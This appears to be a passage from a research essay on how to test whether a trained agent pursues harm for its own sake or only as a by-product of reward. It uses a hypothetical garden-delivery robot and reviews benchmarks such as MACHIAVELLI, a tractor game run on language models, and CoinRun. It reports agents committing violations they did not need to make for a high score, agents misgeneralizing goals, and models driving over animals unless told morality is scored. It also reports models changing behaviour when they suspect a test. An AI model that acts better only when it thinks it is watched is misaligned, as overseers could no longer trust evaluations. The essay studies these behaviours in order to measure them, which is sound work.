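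(90 × 8 − 2 × 0) ÷ √(92 × 8 × 90 × 10) = 720 ÷ 814 ≈ 0.88

The zero comes from eight trips on which the robot broke down before it could take any route to the house, so these figures don't show that the robot must crush plants to earn its reward. The owner still doesn't know what happens when the robot takes the paved path.

The empty cell, reward without harm, therefore matters most. If the robot can earn its reward without the harm, the owner can run a separating test. Otherwise, the robot may be crossing the bed only because there is no other way to get the points. The two trips with harm and no reward are much less informative, because the robot lost the parcel after crossing the bed and so may have crossed expecting a reward.

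A few trips in one cell can change the correlation considerably. If the owner sends the robot down the paved path ten times and it delivers every parcel, the empty cell now holds 10 trips and the correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.54. If a locked gate stops all ten deliveries, the correlation instead rises to 0.94. But 80 more breakdowns at the depot would raise the original figure to 0.98, even though the owner would learn nothing about the garden from them. The owner should therefore report all four counts and explain how the trips in each cell came about, not just give the coefficient. The report should also include what the robot gives up by avoiding the garden, since the paved path earns the same 10 points per parcel but fewer points per hour.

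### Why the robot's own records leave the cell empty

The owner could collect another thousand ordinary trips and still have nothing in that cell. The robot probably tried the paved path early in training, but the first gap earned it more reward, so by the end of training it no longer used the path. Its later records show what it learned to do and omit most of the other things it could do.

Burden and colleagues measured something similar in SafeLife. They trained agents with two standard algorithms for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, then compared them with an agent that acted at random. The random agent had an average exploration rate of 0.35, while the trained agents' rates ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Longer training did not always reduce exploration further.

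Running a random agent is an easy way to get more varied records, but it seldom produces records for the cell the owner needs. In Burden and colleagues' experiment, a random agent earned 18% of the available reward and had a side-effect score of 0.69, far higher than any trained agent's. A random agent in the garden would likewise crush many plants and deliver few parcels.

Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training, may still use routes that the finished agent has dropped, but they are also less capable. The SafeLife agent with the lowest side-effect score, 0.23, had trained for only 5 million steps and passed 4% of its levels. The most successful agent passed 71% with nearly the same score, 0.24.

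Within individual agents trained with one of the algorithms, damage rose with reward until the agent had earned about 40% of what was available, then slowly fell. A correlation coefficient measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could be close to zero for a relationship like this, but a plot of harm against reward would show the rise and fall.

The most direct remedy is a scripted agent that follows a harmless route written out in advance. If a scripted robot delivers parcels along the paved path, reward without harm is possible in that garden. The owner can also close every gap in the hedge to see whether the trained robot is able to use the path, which a script can't show. Neither method reveals what the robot is pursuing, because neither gives it a choice of route.

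Failing to find a harmless way to earn the reward doesn't prove that none exists. In one SafeLife task, agents build patterns while other cells appear at random. Wainwright and Eckersley penalised every change from the starting board, and at a moderate penalty the agents' task score fell from 0.48 to 0.29, while the damage fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. On the same type of task, Turner and colleagues' method increased the reward and removed most of the side effects. The training set-ups differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Wainwright and Eckersley's result clearly reflected their method as well as the task, so it doesn't show that doing the task well requires damage.

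### Points and violations in text games

Pan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games in which the player chooses between written options, which annotators labelled for deception, killing, stealing and other violations. Researchers can train agents on the game's points alone and count the violations separately. A harm score of 100 means that an agent commits as many violations as one choosing at random, so it doesn't mean that the agent is harmless.

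Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran new tests on ten of the games.

| Agent | Points, as % of those available | Violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained for points with a harm penalty | 27.65 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered away from harm | 15.6 | 100 |

The agent trained with a harm penalty kept 93% of the points but committed only about a tenth of the extra violations, so most of those violations were unnecessary for a high score. The first two rows alone would suggest that points come with violations. Steering an agent away from harm after training reduced the score far more, so anyone who had tried only that method would have thought points and violations were much more closely linked.

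These scores don't show why the agent trained for points chose harmful options. That agent scored 172 on the violation label "intending harm". But the label describes the option as written, so an agent that chose the option purely for the points would get the same score as one that wanted the harm.

Low violation scores also need careful interpretation. Mujtaba and colleagues tested an agent built on LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, which scored 104 for violations but earned only 12.84% of the points. It was close to random on both measures, so its result is little evidence of whether a capable agent could avoid harm. They also found that some harms, such as killing and deception, tended to move in opposite directions, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. A single total could hide these shifts from one harm to another.

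More recent benchmarks keep the two scores separate and address some of these problems. *TextQuests* (2025) measures language models' progress through text-based video games and totals the harm they do along the way. It recommends dividing the harm by the number of steps when games differ in length, since an agent that plays longer has more chances to cause harm. Burden and colleagues found more side effects in longer SafeLife episodes. The total is still worth reporting, because an agent could lower its rate by wasting steps.

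In one Craftax task that Singh and colleagues designed, killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food, but the agent can also grow plants to eat, so the researchers know from the start that an agent can do well without killing. A tester who builds in an alternative like this doesn't have to guess whether an empty cell reflects the environment or the agent's habits.

### What could produce the table

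Even complete counts don't show why harm and reward occur together. Any of three causal patterns could have produced the robot's 90 trips with both.

| Pattern | In the garden | If the owner shields the plants and changes nothing else | If the robot stays in the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm → reward | Flattening a shrub opens the way to the house | The reward stops | No harm and no reward |
| Harm ← action → reward | Crossing the bed crushes plants and gets the parcel to the house | The reward continues | No harm and no reward |
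| Harm ← setting → reward | Dry weather kills plants and keeps the robot running | The reward continues | Plants still die, with no reward |

In the first pattern, the shield has to keep the shrub upright, so the robot can't get through. In the second, the owner could lay a rigid grid over the flowers for the wheels to run on. The robot would still deliver its parcels, because crushing the flowers never helped it do so.

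The dry-weather pattern appears if the owner counts every dead plant as harm. It disappears if the owner subtracts the plants that would have died even if the robot had stayed in the depot. But a baseline can't always remove the effect of the setting. Suppose plants snap under the wheels in dry weather but spring back in wet weather, when the robot also tends to break down and earn less reward. The robot causes the damage, but the weather still makes harm and reward rise and fall together.

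Knowing how closely the harm follows the reward narrows down the agent's possible motives but doesn't settle which one it has. Harm can be a means only if it helps produce the reward, or if the agent wrongly believes it does. If the owner finds that crushing plants plays no part in getting parcels to the house, the robot may be indifferent to the plants, or it may have learned to pursue crushing them as an end. A separating test could distinguish these, unless harm and reward are correlated in every situation the robot can reach.

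## Separating harm from reward in tests of a trained agent

After training, the robot's owner cannot change what it learned but can still change the garden. Points no longer alter the robot's policy, so the reward that matters in these tests is the score the robot expects when it chooses a route.

### Four versions of the garden

The robot needs a choice between two routes to the house. One runs through the second gap and the flower bed and takes 5 minutes per round trip. The other crosses the lawn. The owner separately varies whether the bed holds flowers or bare soil and whether the lawn path takes 6 minutes or 4. When the lawn path takes 6 minutes, the robot earns 20 points an hour more by going through the bed than by crossing the lawn, and when it takes 4 minutes, the robot earns 30 fewer.

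| | Bed is quicker | Lawn is quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the bed | Crossing brings harm and extra reward | Crossing brings harm and costs reward |
| Bare soil in the bed | Crossing brings extra reward and no harm | Crossing costs reward and brings no harm |

Suppose the owner records 60 trips in each garden. Robots with four different dispositions might cross the bed this often:

| Robot | Flowers, bed quicker | Flowers, lawn quicker | Soil, bed quicker | Soil, lawn quicker |
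|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to flowers | 58 | 3 | 57 | 2 |
| Wants parcels and crushed flowers | 59 | 52 | 58 | 3 |
| Dislikes crushing flowers | 4 | 1 | 58 | 2 |
| Acts from habit | 58 | 57 | 59 | 58 |

When the owner started to worry, the garden had flowers in the bed, and crossing the bed was quicker than crossing the lawn. Three of the four robots behave the same way under those conditions. Making the lawn quicker distinguishes the robot that wants flowers crushed from the indifferent one. Then also replacing the flowers with soil distinguishes the robot that wants flowers crushed from the one acting from habit.

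The most useful single figure is the number of crossings over flowers minus the number over soil, both counted when the lawn is the quicker route. It is 49 for the robot that wants flowers crushed, 1 for the indifferent robot and −1 for the robot acting from habit. The subtraction also cancels the effect of faults that affect both gardens equally, such as a map that shows the lawn as a pond.

The owner should run the four gardens in random order and start every trip from the same saved copy of the robot. Otherwise, if the robot learns during the test, what happened in the first garden might change how it behaves in the last. Animal researchers can't restart their subjects from a saved copy. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained machine can be copied exactly, so two copies that differ only in what the experimenter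 did to them make an ideal comparison. They add that identical copies can still act differently on the same input, because many systems choose partly at random, so the experimenter has to compare repeated runs.

The owner usually needs to test more than one lawn path that is quicker than the bed. Avoiding the bed loses the robot 60 points an hour when the lawn path takes 10 minutes and 20 when it takes 6. It makes no difference at 5 minutes, and it gains the robot 30 points an hour at 4 minutes and 80 at 3. The robot crushes 12 plants an hour in the bed, so if it stays there when the lawn path takes 4 minutes but leaves when it takes 3, it values a crushed plant at between 2.5 and 6.7 points. To detect a weaker wish to crush plants, the owner needs lawn paths only slightly quicker than the bed. A path 5 seconds quicker would gain the robot about 2 points an hour and would reveal a wish worth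 0.2 points a plant, if the robot can notice so small a difference.

When crossing the lawn earns exactly as much reward as crossing the flowers, a robot that is indifferent to crushing flowers may take either route. This is still a good test for dislike, because a robot with even a slight aversion to crushing flowers should take the lawn.

### Ability, defaults and objects

A robot might stay in the flower bed because it can't follow the lawn path. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of whether an agent has a goal, since an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. The owner can check by penalizing the robot for using the bed, for example by adding a ditch where it loses 50 points. If the robot then takes the lawn path, it is able to follow it, and its earlier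 choice of the bed needs another explanation.

The new path could also disrupt the robot simply because it is new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of 15 Atari games they had trained on. People adapted easily to the simpler versions, but the agents' scores fell. A robot like these agents might stray into the flowers after any change to the garden, even one meant to help it. The owner should therefore also test a sham change, such as a strip of the same paving that leads nowhere useful. If the sham alone changes how often the robot crosses the bed, the owner can't attribute the real path's effect to the reward the robot gives up by taking it. The goal-directedness study used a related check. It rearranged a grid in ways that kept the task equally difficult and tested whether the agent behaved the same.

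Defaults matter because they determine what happens when the agent makes no choice. If the robot's navigation system proposes the flower bed and waits for an objection, a robot that never objects will crush flowers without having chosen to. The system should propose the lawn in half of the trials. The owner also needs to count missing and unreadable answers separately from decisions to cross the flower bed.

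Finally, a robot that drives over flowers may drive over anything. Bare soil removes the obstacle along with the harm, so the owner should also test the bed with cardboard tubes of the same height and stiffness as the flowers. If the robot crosses tubes and flowers equally often, it is responding to obstacles in general. If it crosses flowers more often, even though it gives up the same reward to cross either, it is responding to something about the flowers.

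### Nine models on a tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is a test with several of these features, run on nine language models. In its game, one model controls a crew of two tractors bringing in corn across a pasture. The model picks a crop and an autopilot drives the shortest route to it. When something stands in the way, the tractor stops and the model must choose whether to drive over it, swerve around it or leave the pasture altogether. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel. Driving over an animal or a hay bale carries no penalty, while driving over a rock wastes 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor.

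The prompt names the obstacle and states how much fuel each option uses, so a model that drives over a pig had the word "pig" in its prompt. Each decision goes to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier ones. According to the instructions, the crew is scored on crops delivered, teamwork and "morality", a term deliberately left undefined. The instructions don't list the treatment of animals among the things scored. Each of the nine models played 30 shifts, and together they made 7,201 decisions. A program counted the results, so no AI judge had to interpret them.

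| Model | Animals driven over | Hay bales driven over | Animals driven over without the moral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
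| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

The rocks served as the competence control. No model hit more than 1% of them, so all nine could take the prices into account and steer around an obstacle when there was a reason to. The hay bales served as the object control. Seven of the nine models drove over bales more often than animals, most of them far more often, so they were not ignoring whatever was in front of them. GPT-4o mini drove over nearly everything except rocks. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly everything, and in its messages to the crew it gave avoiding damage as its reason for going around bales. Sol apparently treated bales as worth protecting, so for Sol they are a poor stand-in for an object nobody minds losing.

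Half the animals were farm animals and half were wild, and all nine models drove over the wild ones more often, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no such preference, all nine would differ in the same direction by chance about 4 times in 1,000. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were property, though they note that some of the wild species could also count as pests. A low kill rate may reflect concern for the farmer's assets as well as for animals.

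### What the moral instruction changed

When the researchers removed the moral instruction, the kill rate rose above 84% in every model that had spared most of its animals and had a usable comparison. They excluded Claude Sonnet 5's run because its reasoning was effectively switched off. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, which don't reason step by step before answering, had already killed nearly every animal with the instruction in place, and their kill rates barely changed.

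The sparing is harder to interpret than it looks, because the instructions listed morality as one of the three things the crew would be scored on. A model may therefore have expected to gain score by swerving. Under the price rule, sparing a pig meant giving up 2 fuel, less whatever the model thought the good deed would earn. The models may have spared animals for the score, or because the word "morality" reminded them that consequences matter. Brazilek and colleagues accept that the models' written reasoning fits both explanations. Reward is therefore a confound in interpreting good behaviour as well as bad.

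Without the moral instruction, the only stated downside is fuel use, and the models' choices are mostly consistent with indifference to the animals. DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove on. Sol, a partial exception, still spared about 15% of animals but only 1% of bales, so it kept some of its preference for sparing animals.

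Two other changes had large effects although they altered neither the harm nor the fuel at stake. With the moral instruction in place, switching off step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. The briefing also contained four points on how to drive, left over from an earlier version of the game, and none of them mentioned animals. Removing them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4% and Sonnet 5's from 18% to about 3%. Gemini's rate stayed at 4.8% when text of the same length but without rules took their place, so the shorter prompt did not cause the drop. A tester claiming that a model values an animal at a certain amount of fuel should therefore repeat the measurement under several wordings, since the wording may matter more than the fuel.

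### Prices from zero to eight

About 22% of swerves required no extra fuel, because the way around the animal was as long as the way through it. Some models still drove over animals in these cases. Brazilek and colleagues say the transcripts generally show nonchalance rather than cruelty. The models may have been indifferent, since one that disliked killing animals even slightly should have swerved. Or they may have been going along with the default, because the autopilot had already planned the route through the animal and "continue" kept that route. Separating these explanations would require the autopilot to plan the detour in half of the cases and ask the model whether to drive over the animal instead.

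The game also treats an unreadable answer as a decision to drive on. This happened in only 0.2% of cases among the nine models, too rarely to matter. But the researchers had to drop Claude Opus 5 because it returned no answer in 26.5% of animal encounters, and the provider reported a content filter in those cases. If the missing answers had been scored as decisions to drive on, the model would have appeared to run over more than a quarter of the animals it met.

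In a further experiment on six models, the researchers raised the fuel used by swerving to as much as 8 units. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit and 38.7% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by only about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's did not visibly change. Four of the six models killed animals reliably more often as swerving used more fuel. A model indifferent to the animals would drive over nearly all of them whenever swerving used any fuel, so a rate that rises with the fuel used suggests that the model has some reason to spare animals and weighs it against fuel. The researchers stopped at 8 because hitting a rock takes 10 fuel. If swerving used more than 10, hitting the rock would save fuel, and the rocks could no longer be used to test whether a model understood the game.

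Fuel is an imperfect measure of what a model gives up to spare animals, because no tractor ever ran out of it. Terra spared almost every animal and still delivered more of its own corn than any other model. When a model decides, it can't predict whether using 2 units of fuel will reduce the corn it delivers, so nobody knows how much score it expects to lose.

### The missing condition

The rocks, bales and animals fill three of the four conditions of the garden test.

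| | Driving on saves fuel or costs no more | Driving on wastes fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in the way | 0.4% to 98.8% driven over | Not tested |
| Object in the way | Hay bales: 1% to 100% driven over | Rocks: at most 1% driven over |

The test lacks a condition in which driving over an animal uses more fuel than avoiding it. Without that condition, nobody can tell whether GPT-4o mini is indifferent to animals or prefers to run them over. It drove over 98.8% of animals and 99% of bales. A preference for killing animals could hardly have raised the animal rate above the bale rate, which was already close to 100%. Any such preference would also be hidden in the runs without the moral instruction, where every model in the comparison drove over at least 99% of bales.

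The game already supports this test. Suppose driving over an animal or a bale uses 6 fuel and swerving uses 2, so that swerving saves 4. An indifferent model should swerve around both, as it does around rocks. If it still drives over animals but swerves around bales, it is giving up fuel for something about the animals. Testers should leave out the moral instruction, so that the model doesn't avoid animals because it expects a morality score, and should try several savings between 1 and 8 fuel.

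One existing experiment comes close. Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals was scored. Sonnet's kill rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6% and Haiku's from 7.5% to 0.4%. Driving over an animal still saved fuel but presumably now lowered the score, so avoiding animals was probably to the model's advantage overall. Neither model pursued animal deaths at the expense of its score, at least under a briefing that also revealed what was being tested. The result doesn't show that either model cares about animals, since one that cared only about its score would have done the same. The researchers didn't try this on GPT-4o mini, the model for which the answer is most in doubt.

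### Testing for habit in rats

An agent that keeps causing harm after the harm stops bringing reward may be pursuing the harm, or it may be repeating a routine that training rewarded. Psychologists have two experimental designs for telling purposeful actions from habits, both developed with rats.

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward worthless after the animal has learned to earn it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed. They then taught half of the rats to dislike the earned food and the other half to dislike the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any food, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others, so they had been pressing at least partly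 to get that particular food. A later check found the two groups' aversions about equally strong, so learning to dislike a food could not by itself explain the difference.

In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) explains that researchers identify habits by the opposite result. A rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for a pellet that it would refuse to eat.

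The final stage has to be free of rewards because otherwise the rat could learn something new during the test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had learned to dislike their food kept pressing the lever when no food came. They visited the food tray less, which confirmed that the food had lost its value to them. When pressing produced the food again, the comparison rats, which got saline instead of the drug eticlopride, pressed less, presumably because the nauseating food now punished each press. An experimenter who had provided food throughout the test would have missed the habit in those rats.

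The other design, contingency degradation, leaves the reward as valuable as before but gives it out whether or not the animal acts. Psychologists measure how much an outcome depends on an action by

ΔP = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. For every second of the session, he set one probability of water if the rat pressed and another if it did not. When he made the two equal, so that the difference between them (ΔP) was zero, the rats pressed less, even though a press was as likely to bring water as before. They pressed less because pressing no longer changed their chance of getting water.

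*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* adds a control that is well suited to tests of agents. Each rat had two actions that earned different foods, and only one of the foods also came for free. If a rat cuts back only on the action that earns that food, tiredness or a full stomach can't easily explain the change.

### Telling a habit from a wish to harm

In the garden, the owner can devalue deliveries by announcing that parcels no longer earn points while some other job, such as watering the greenhouse, still does. A robot that crossed the bed for the points should stop. A robot that wants to crush flowers will continue, and so will a robot acting from habit. To tell these two apart, the owner also has to remove the flowers. If the robot stops crossing once the bed is bare soil, the flowers were its reason, but if it keeps crossing, it is probably repeating a routine.

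Contingency degradation works like the guarantee test. The owner gives the robot the same points whichever route it takes and flattens the whole bed before every trip, which brings ΔP to zero for both the points and the crushed flowers. If the robot still crosses the bed, it is probably following a routine or pursuing some aim the owner has not thought of.

Both designs assume that the robot finds out about the change. A policy with fixed weights can learn that parcels have become worthless only from what it observes. Without that information, its persistence shows ignorance rather than habit. A language model can read an announcement in its instructions. A simpler robot may need a signal it learned to use during training, such as a display of the points each route earns.

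Asking the agent whether it has understood is a useful check but not enough. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found patients whose actions didn't match what they knew. According to a later account by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, the patients knew as well as healthy people how their actions and the rewards were related, but responded more than healthy people when acting made less difference to the reward. An agent could likewise report correctly that crossing earns nothing and still cross.

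The amount of training is a poor guide to whether an agent has a habit. Bouton describes rats that pressed a lever during a 30-second tone and were still pressing for the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures can produce a habit in about 360. Predictability seemed to be what mattered in these experiments. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone developed a habit, while rats that could earn one in only half of the tones did not, even when the total number of rewarded presses was the same. We shouldn't assume that trained agents resemble rats in this respect, but if they do, a robot that earned a delivery on nearly every crossing would be a likely candidate for habit.

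People are even harder to train into habits in the laboratory. Molinero and colleagues had 50 students press keys for coins over three days. During training, a press earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing. In the test, a press still earned coins 60% of the time but waiting earned them 90% of the time, so pressing now cost money, much like a negative price of avoidance. The students slowed from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second on a key they had practised in 24 blocks, and from 0.88 to 0.36 on a key practised in only 6. The extra practice had no detectable effect in this experiment or in two others.

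Moving the robot to an unfamiliar garden might also expose a habit, because a rat's habit weakens outside the place where the rat learned it. But Bouton reports that a change of surroundings can make the behaviour purposeful again. The new garden might therefore remove the habit the owner is looking for, and the robot could go back to its routine at home. At least some of the trials should take place in the original garden, with as little altered as possible.

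### Using these designs on artificial agents

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a theory in which purposeful behaviour comes from a model-based system, which works out where its actions lead, and habit comes from a model-free system, which relies on values stored from past experience. Because reinforcement-learning researchers already distinguish these two kinds of control, devaluation is a natural test for an artificial agent.

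Schulz and Scheuber propose such a test but don't report running it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then make one outcome worthless, either by announcing the change or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. They would then test both copies without feedback. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. If the cause is overly strong habits, only the heavily trained copy should keep taking the action that earns the worthless outcome, and it should still identify which action earns which outcome. If the cause is difficulty connecting actions to outcomes, both copies should keep taking that action, and both should do badly when tested on what each action earns.

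They warn that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone rules out few explanations. Where they can find the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, they would disable it. If the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome, excess habit was the better explanation. Most robot owners couldn't do this, but could compare a late checkpoint with an early one.

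In an earlier experiment, Schulz and Scheuber manipulated contingency directly. They trained identical copies of a small language model in pairs. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment concerned learned helplessness, not habit, but it shows that testers can vary contingency in an artificial agent while holding actions and rewards equal, which is hard to do with animals.

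### When the agent stops

If the robot leaves the flower bed as soon as the lawn is quicker, the owner has good evidence that it doesn't want flowers crushed for their own sake, or doesn't want it much. This doesn't show that the harm was incidental, because a robot that used the harm as a means to an end would have stopped too.

The robot that flattens a shrub to get through the hedge leaves it alone when the owner opens a quicker route. So does a robot that used to clip the shrub by swinging wide on the turn, without taking account of it. To tell them apart, the owner can send each robot back along the old route, after clearing the gap and planting a new shrub beside it, where a wide turn would hit the shrub but a careful one would not. The robot that swings wide flattens the new shrub too. The robot that flattened the old shrub to get through has no reason to flatten the new one, so it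 drives through the gap.

The difference affects what each robot will do later. The clumsy robot damages whatever stands in its way, while a robot that treats flattening as a tool may leave its route to flatten a shrub that hides a shortcut. The owner can test for this too, by planting a shrub off the usual route and letting the robot discover a quicker path behind it. If the robot detours to flatten the shrub, it is willing to use harm as a means, although this would not prove that it did so in the original garden.

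For any model that cared only about fuel, the harm in the tractor game was incidental, because driving straight on would have saved the same amount of fuel if the pig had wandered off. A version in which an animal's death opened a gate to more corn would test whether the same models would kill as a means of getting it.

### How many trials

Suppose the robot takes the lawn on all 60 trips with flowers in the bed. Its true rate of crossing the bed could still be well above zero. If it crosses with probability q on each trip, the chance of no crossing in 60 trips is (1 − q)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 4.9%. The owner can rule out rates above roughly 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a 5% rate, a robot that makes 12 trips an hour would cross the bed about once every 100 minutes. When no trial shows harm, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the 95% upper limit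 on the rate. Ruling out rates above 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless trials, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The owner needs about 75 trips in each garden to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crossing rates of 5% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% takes more than 400 trips in each garden.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the 60 trips consist of 10 in each of 6 gardens, and a garden's layout determines what the robot does there, the owner has only 6 independent observations, and the robot might crush flowers in as many as 39% of gardens. Brazilek and colleagues therefore treat each set of 30 shifts as 30 observations, however many animals the tractors met. The number of encounters also varied between models, because a spared animal can block the road again. Models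 that spared animals had 24 to 30 encounters a shift, and the others had 5 or 6. Terra drove over 3 animals in 712 encounters, but none in the 217 that were its first with a particular animal. For the other models, counting only first encounters changed the kill rate by at most 5.5 points.

Three runs of the whole experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same day and with the same settings, gave kill rates of 38.7%, 40.3% and 45.1%. A difference of a few points between two models in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

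### Agents that recognise a test

More trials don't help if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Brazilek and colleagues left the treatment of animals off the list of scored items partly for this reason. They also measured the effect of suspicion by telling two models that the shift was an evaluation, without saying what it evaluated. Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19.0% to 10.1%. Haiku 4.5's fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, which could easily be chance. Both changes were smaller than the effect of saying that animals counted, so a model may be affected less by knowing that it is in a test than by knowing what the test is for.

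Suspicion can also increase harm. In one case, DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that driving over an animal was acceptable because it was only a game, though it rarely drove over any. Gemini said the harm was not real but that it would treat the animals with respect anyway, yet it killed far more of them than DeepSeek did. Across the models, whether a model called the task a game or simulation did not predict whether it spared animals.

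Experiments on people have the same difficulty. Schulz and Scheuber cite Orne's finding that participants who work out what an experimenter expects can behave accordingly. Language models' training data also includes a great deal about experiments. Schulz and Scheuber suggest showing the materials to models from other developers, which take no part in the experiment, and asking them to predict the result. A tester could adapt this by showing those models the briefing and asking what the test measures. If most of them answer "whether the agent spares animals", the model under test could work that out too.

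Comparing the gardens gives some protection against the robot suspecting a test. If suspicion makes it more careful everywhere, it will cross both flowers and soil less often, and the difference between them will remain unless both rates fall nearly to zero. The comparison gives no protection if the robot recognises that the test is about the flowers and behaves well only around them. To check for this, the owner can open the quicker lawn path on ordinary working days, without announcing a test or rearranging anything else, and compare the robot's choices with those it made in the trial.

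## Separating harm from reward during training

The tests so far study a robot that has already been trained. Its manufacturer can also train new robots, some in gardens where crushed flowers always come with reward and some in gardens where they don't. If the two groups then behave differently in a garden where crushed flowers and reward don't always occur together, the manufacturer learns how the link between them during training affected what the robots pursue. Researchers have run experiments like this in simple video games and, more recently, on language models.

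### Matched groups of robots

Suppose the manufacturer trains ten robots in gardens where the flowers are always on the quicker route and never on the slower one. It trains ten more in gardens where the flowers are randomly placed on one of the two routes. Both groups have the same design, number of training trips and scoring rule, which counts only parcels. All twenty robots then go into a new garden where the flowers are on the slower route, so a robot that crosses them scores 30 fewer points an hour. If seven robots from the first group cross the flowers and none from the second does, the likely cause is the link between flowers and reward in the first group's training.

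The first group also crushed about twice as many flowers in training, which might by itself explain what they did. To check, the manufacturer can train a third group with flowers on both routes. These robots crush flowers on every trip, but they can't use the flowers to tell which route is quicker. If they avoid flowers in the new garden, the number crushed in training doesn't explain what the first group did.

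A robot from the first group could also be following flowers only because they mark the quick route, not because it wants to crush them. To test this, the manufacturer could cover the flowers on one slow route with a rigid grid and leave those on another slow route exposed. A robot that uses flowers only as a marker should take either route, while one that wants to crush them should prefer the route with exposed flowers.

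The manufacturer should count robots rather than trips, because a thousand trips by one robot from each group would give only one observation of each kind of training. Suppose the training made no difference. With three robots in each group, every robot in the first would still cross flowers more often than every robot in the second about 1 time in 20. With five in each group, the chance would be 1 in 252.

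### The robot under suspicion

The main weakness of this design is that none of the new robots is the one the owner suspects. The experiment shows what a training process tends to produce, so even if seven of ten retrained robots seek out flowers, the owner's robot could be like the other three. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that two versions of a network can do equally well in training and still behave differently in new situations. Which version emerges depends partly on the kind of solution the training method favours and partly on chance, including the network's random starting weights.

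The result is still useful as a starting probability. Suppose the owner's robot then stays in the flower bed during a separating test, which is 16 times as likely if it wants to crush flowers as if it is indifferent. If 70% of retrained robots want to crush flowers, the probability that the owner's robot does too rises from 70% to about 97%. If only 1% do, it rises from 1% to about 14%. The same behaviour therefore supports quite different conclusions, depending on what the training process usually produces.

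This works only if the new robots went through nearly the same training as the suspect. Retraining a large language model several times is expensive, so researchers often use smaller models or add a short stage of training to an existing one. Training the suspect itself in new gardens doesn't solve the problem, because the extra training may change what it pursues. Researchers who try this should save a copy of the original first.

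### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

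The researchers also trained agents that differed in how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past it, and more random levels reduced it further. The scoring rule was the same throughout, so the coin's position in training evidently shaped what the agents learned to pursue. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that even agents trained with the coin only in the last 20% of the level, at varying positions, later went to coins anywhere in the level.

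Counting coins would have given a misleading picture of the original agent. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The difference was probably due to the agent being a little better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, rather than to its wanting coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

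Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward, so it had apparently been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end. The same check would work for harm. If a robot crushes as many flowers when it can't detect them as when it can, the flowers probably have little effect on which route it chooses.

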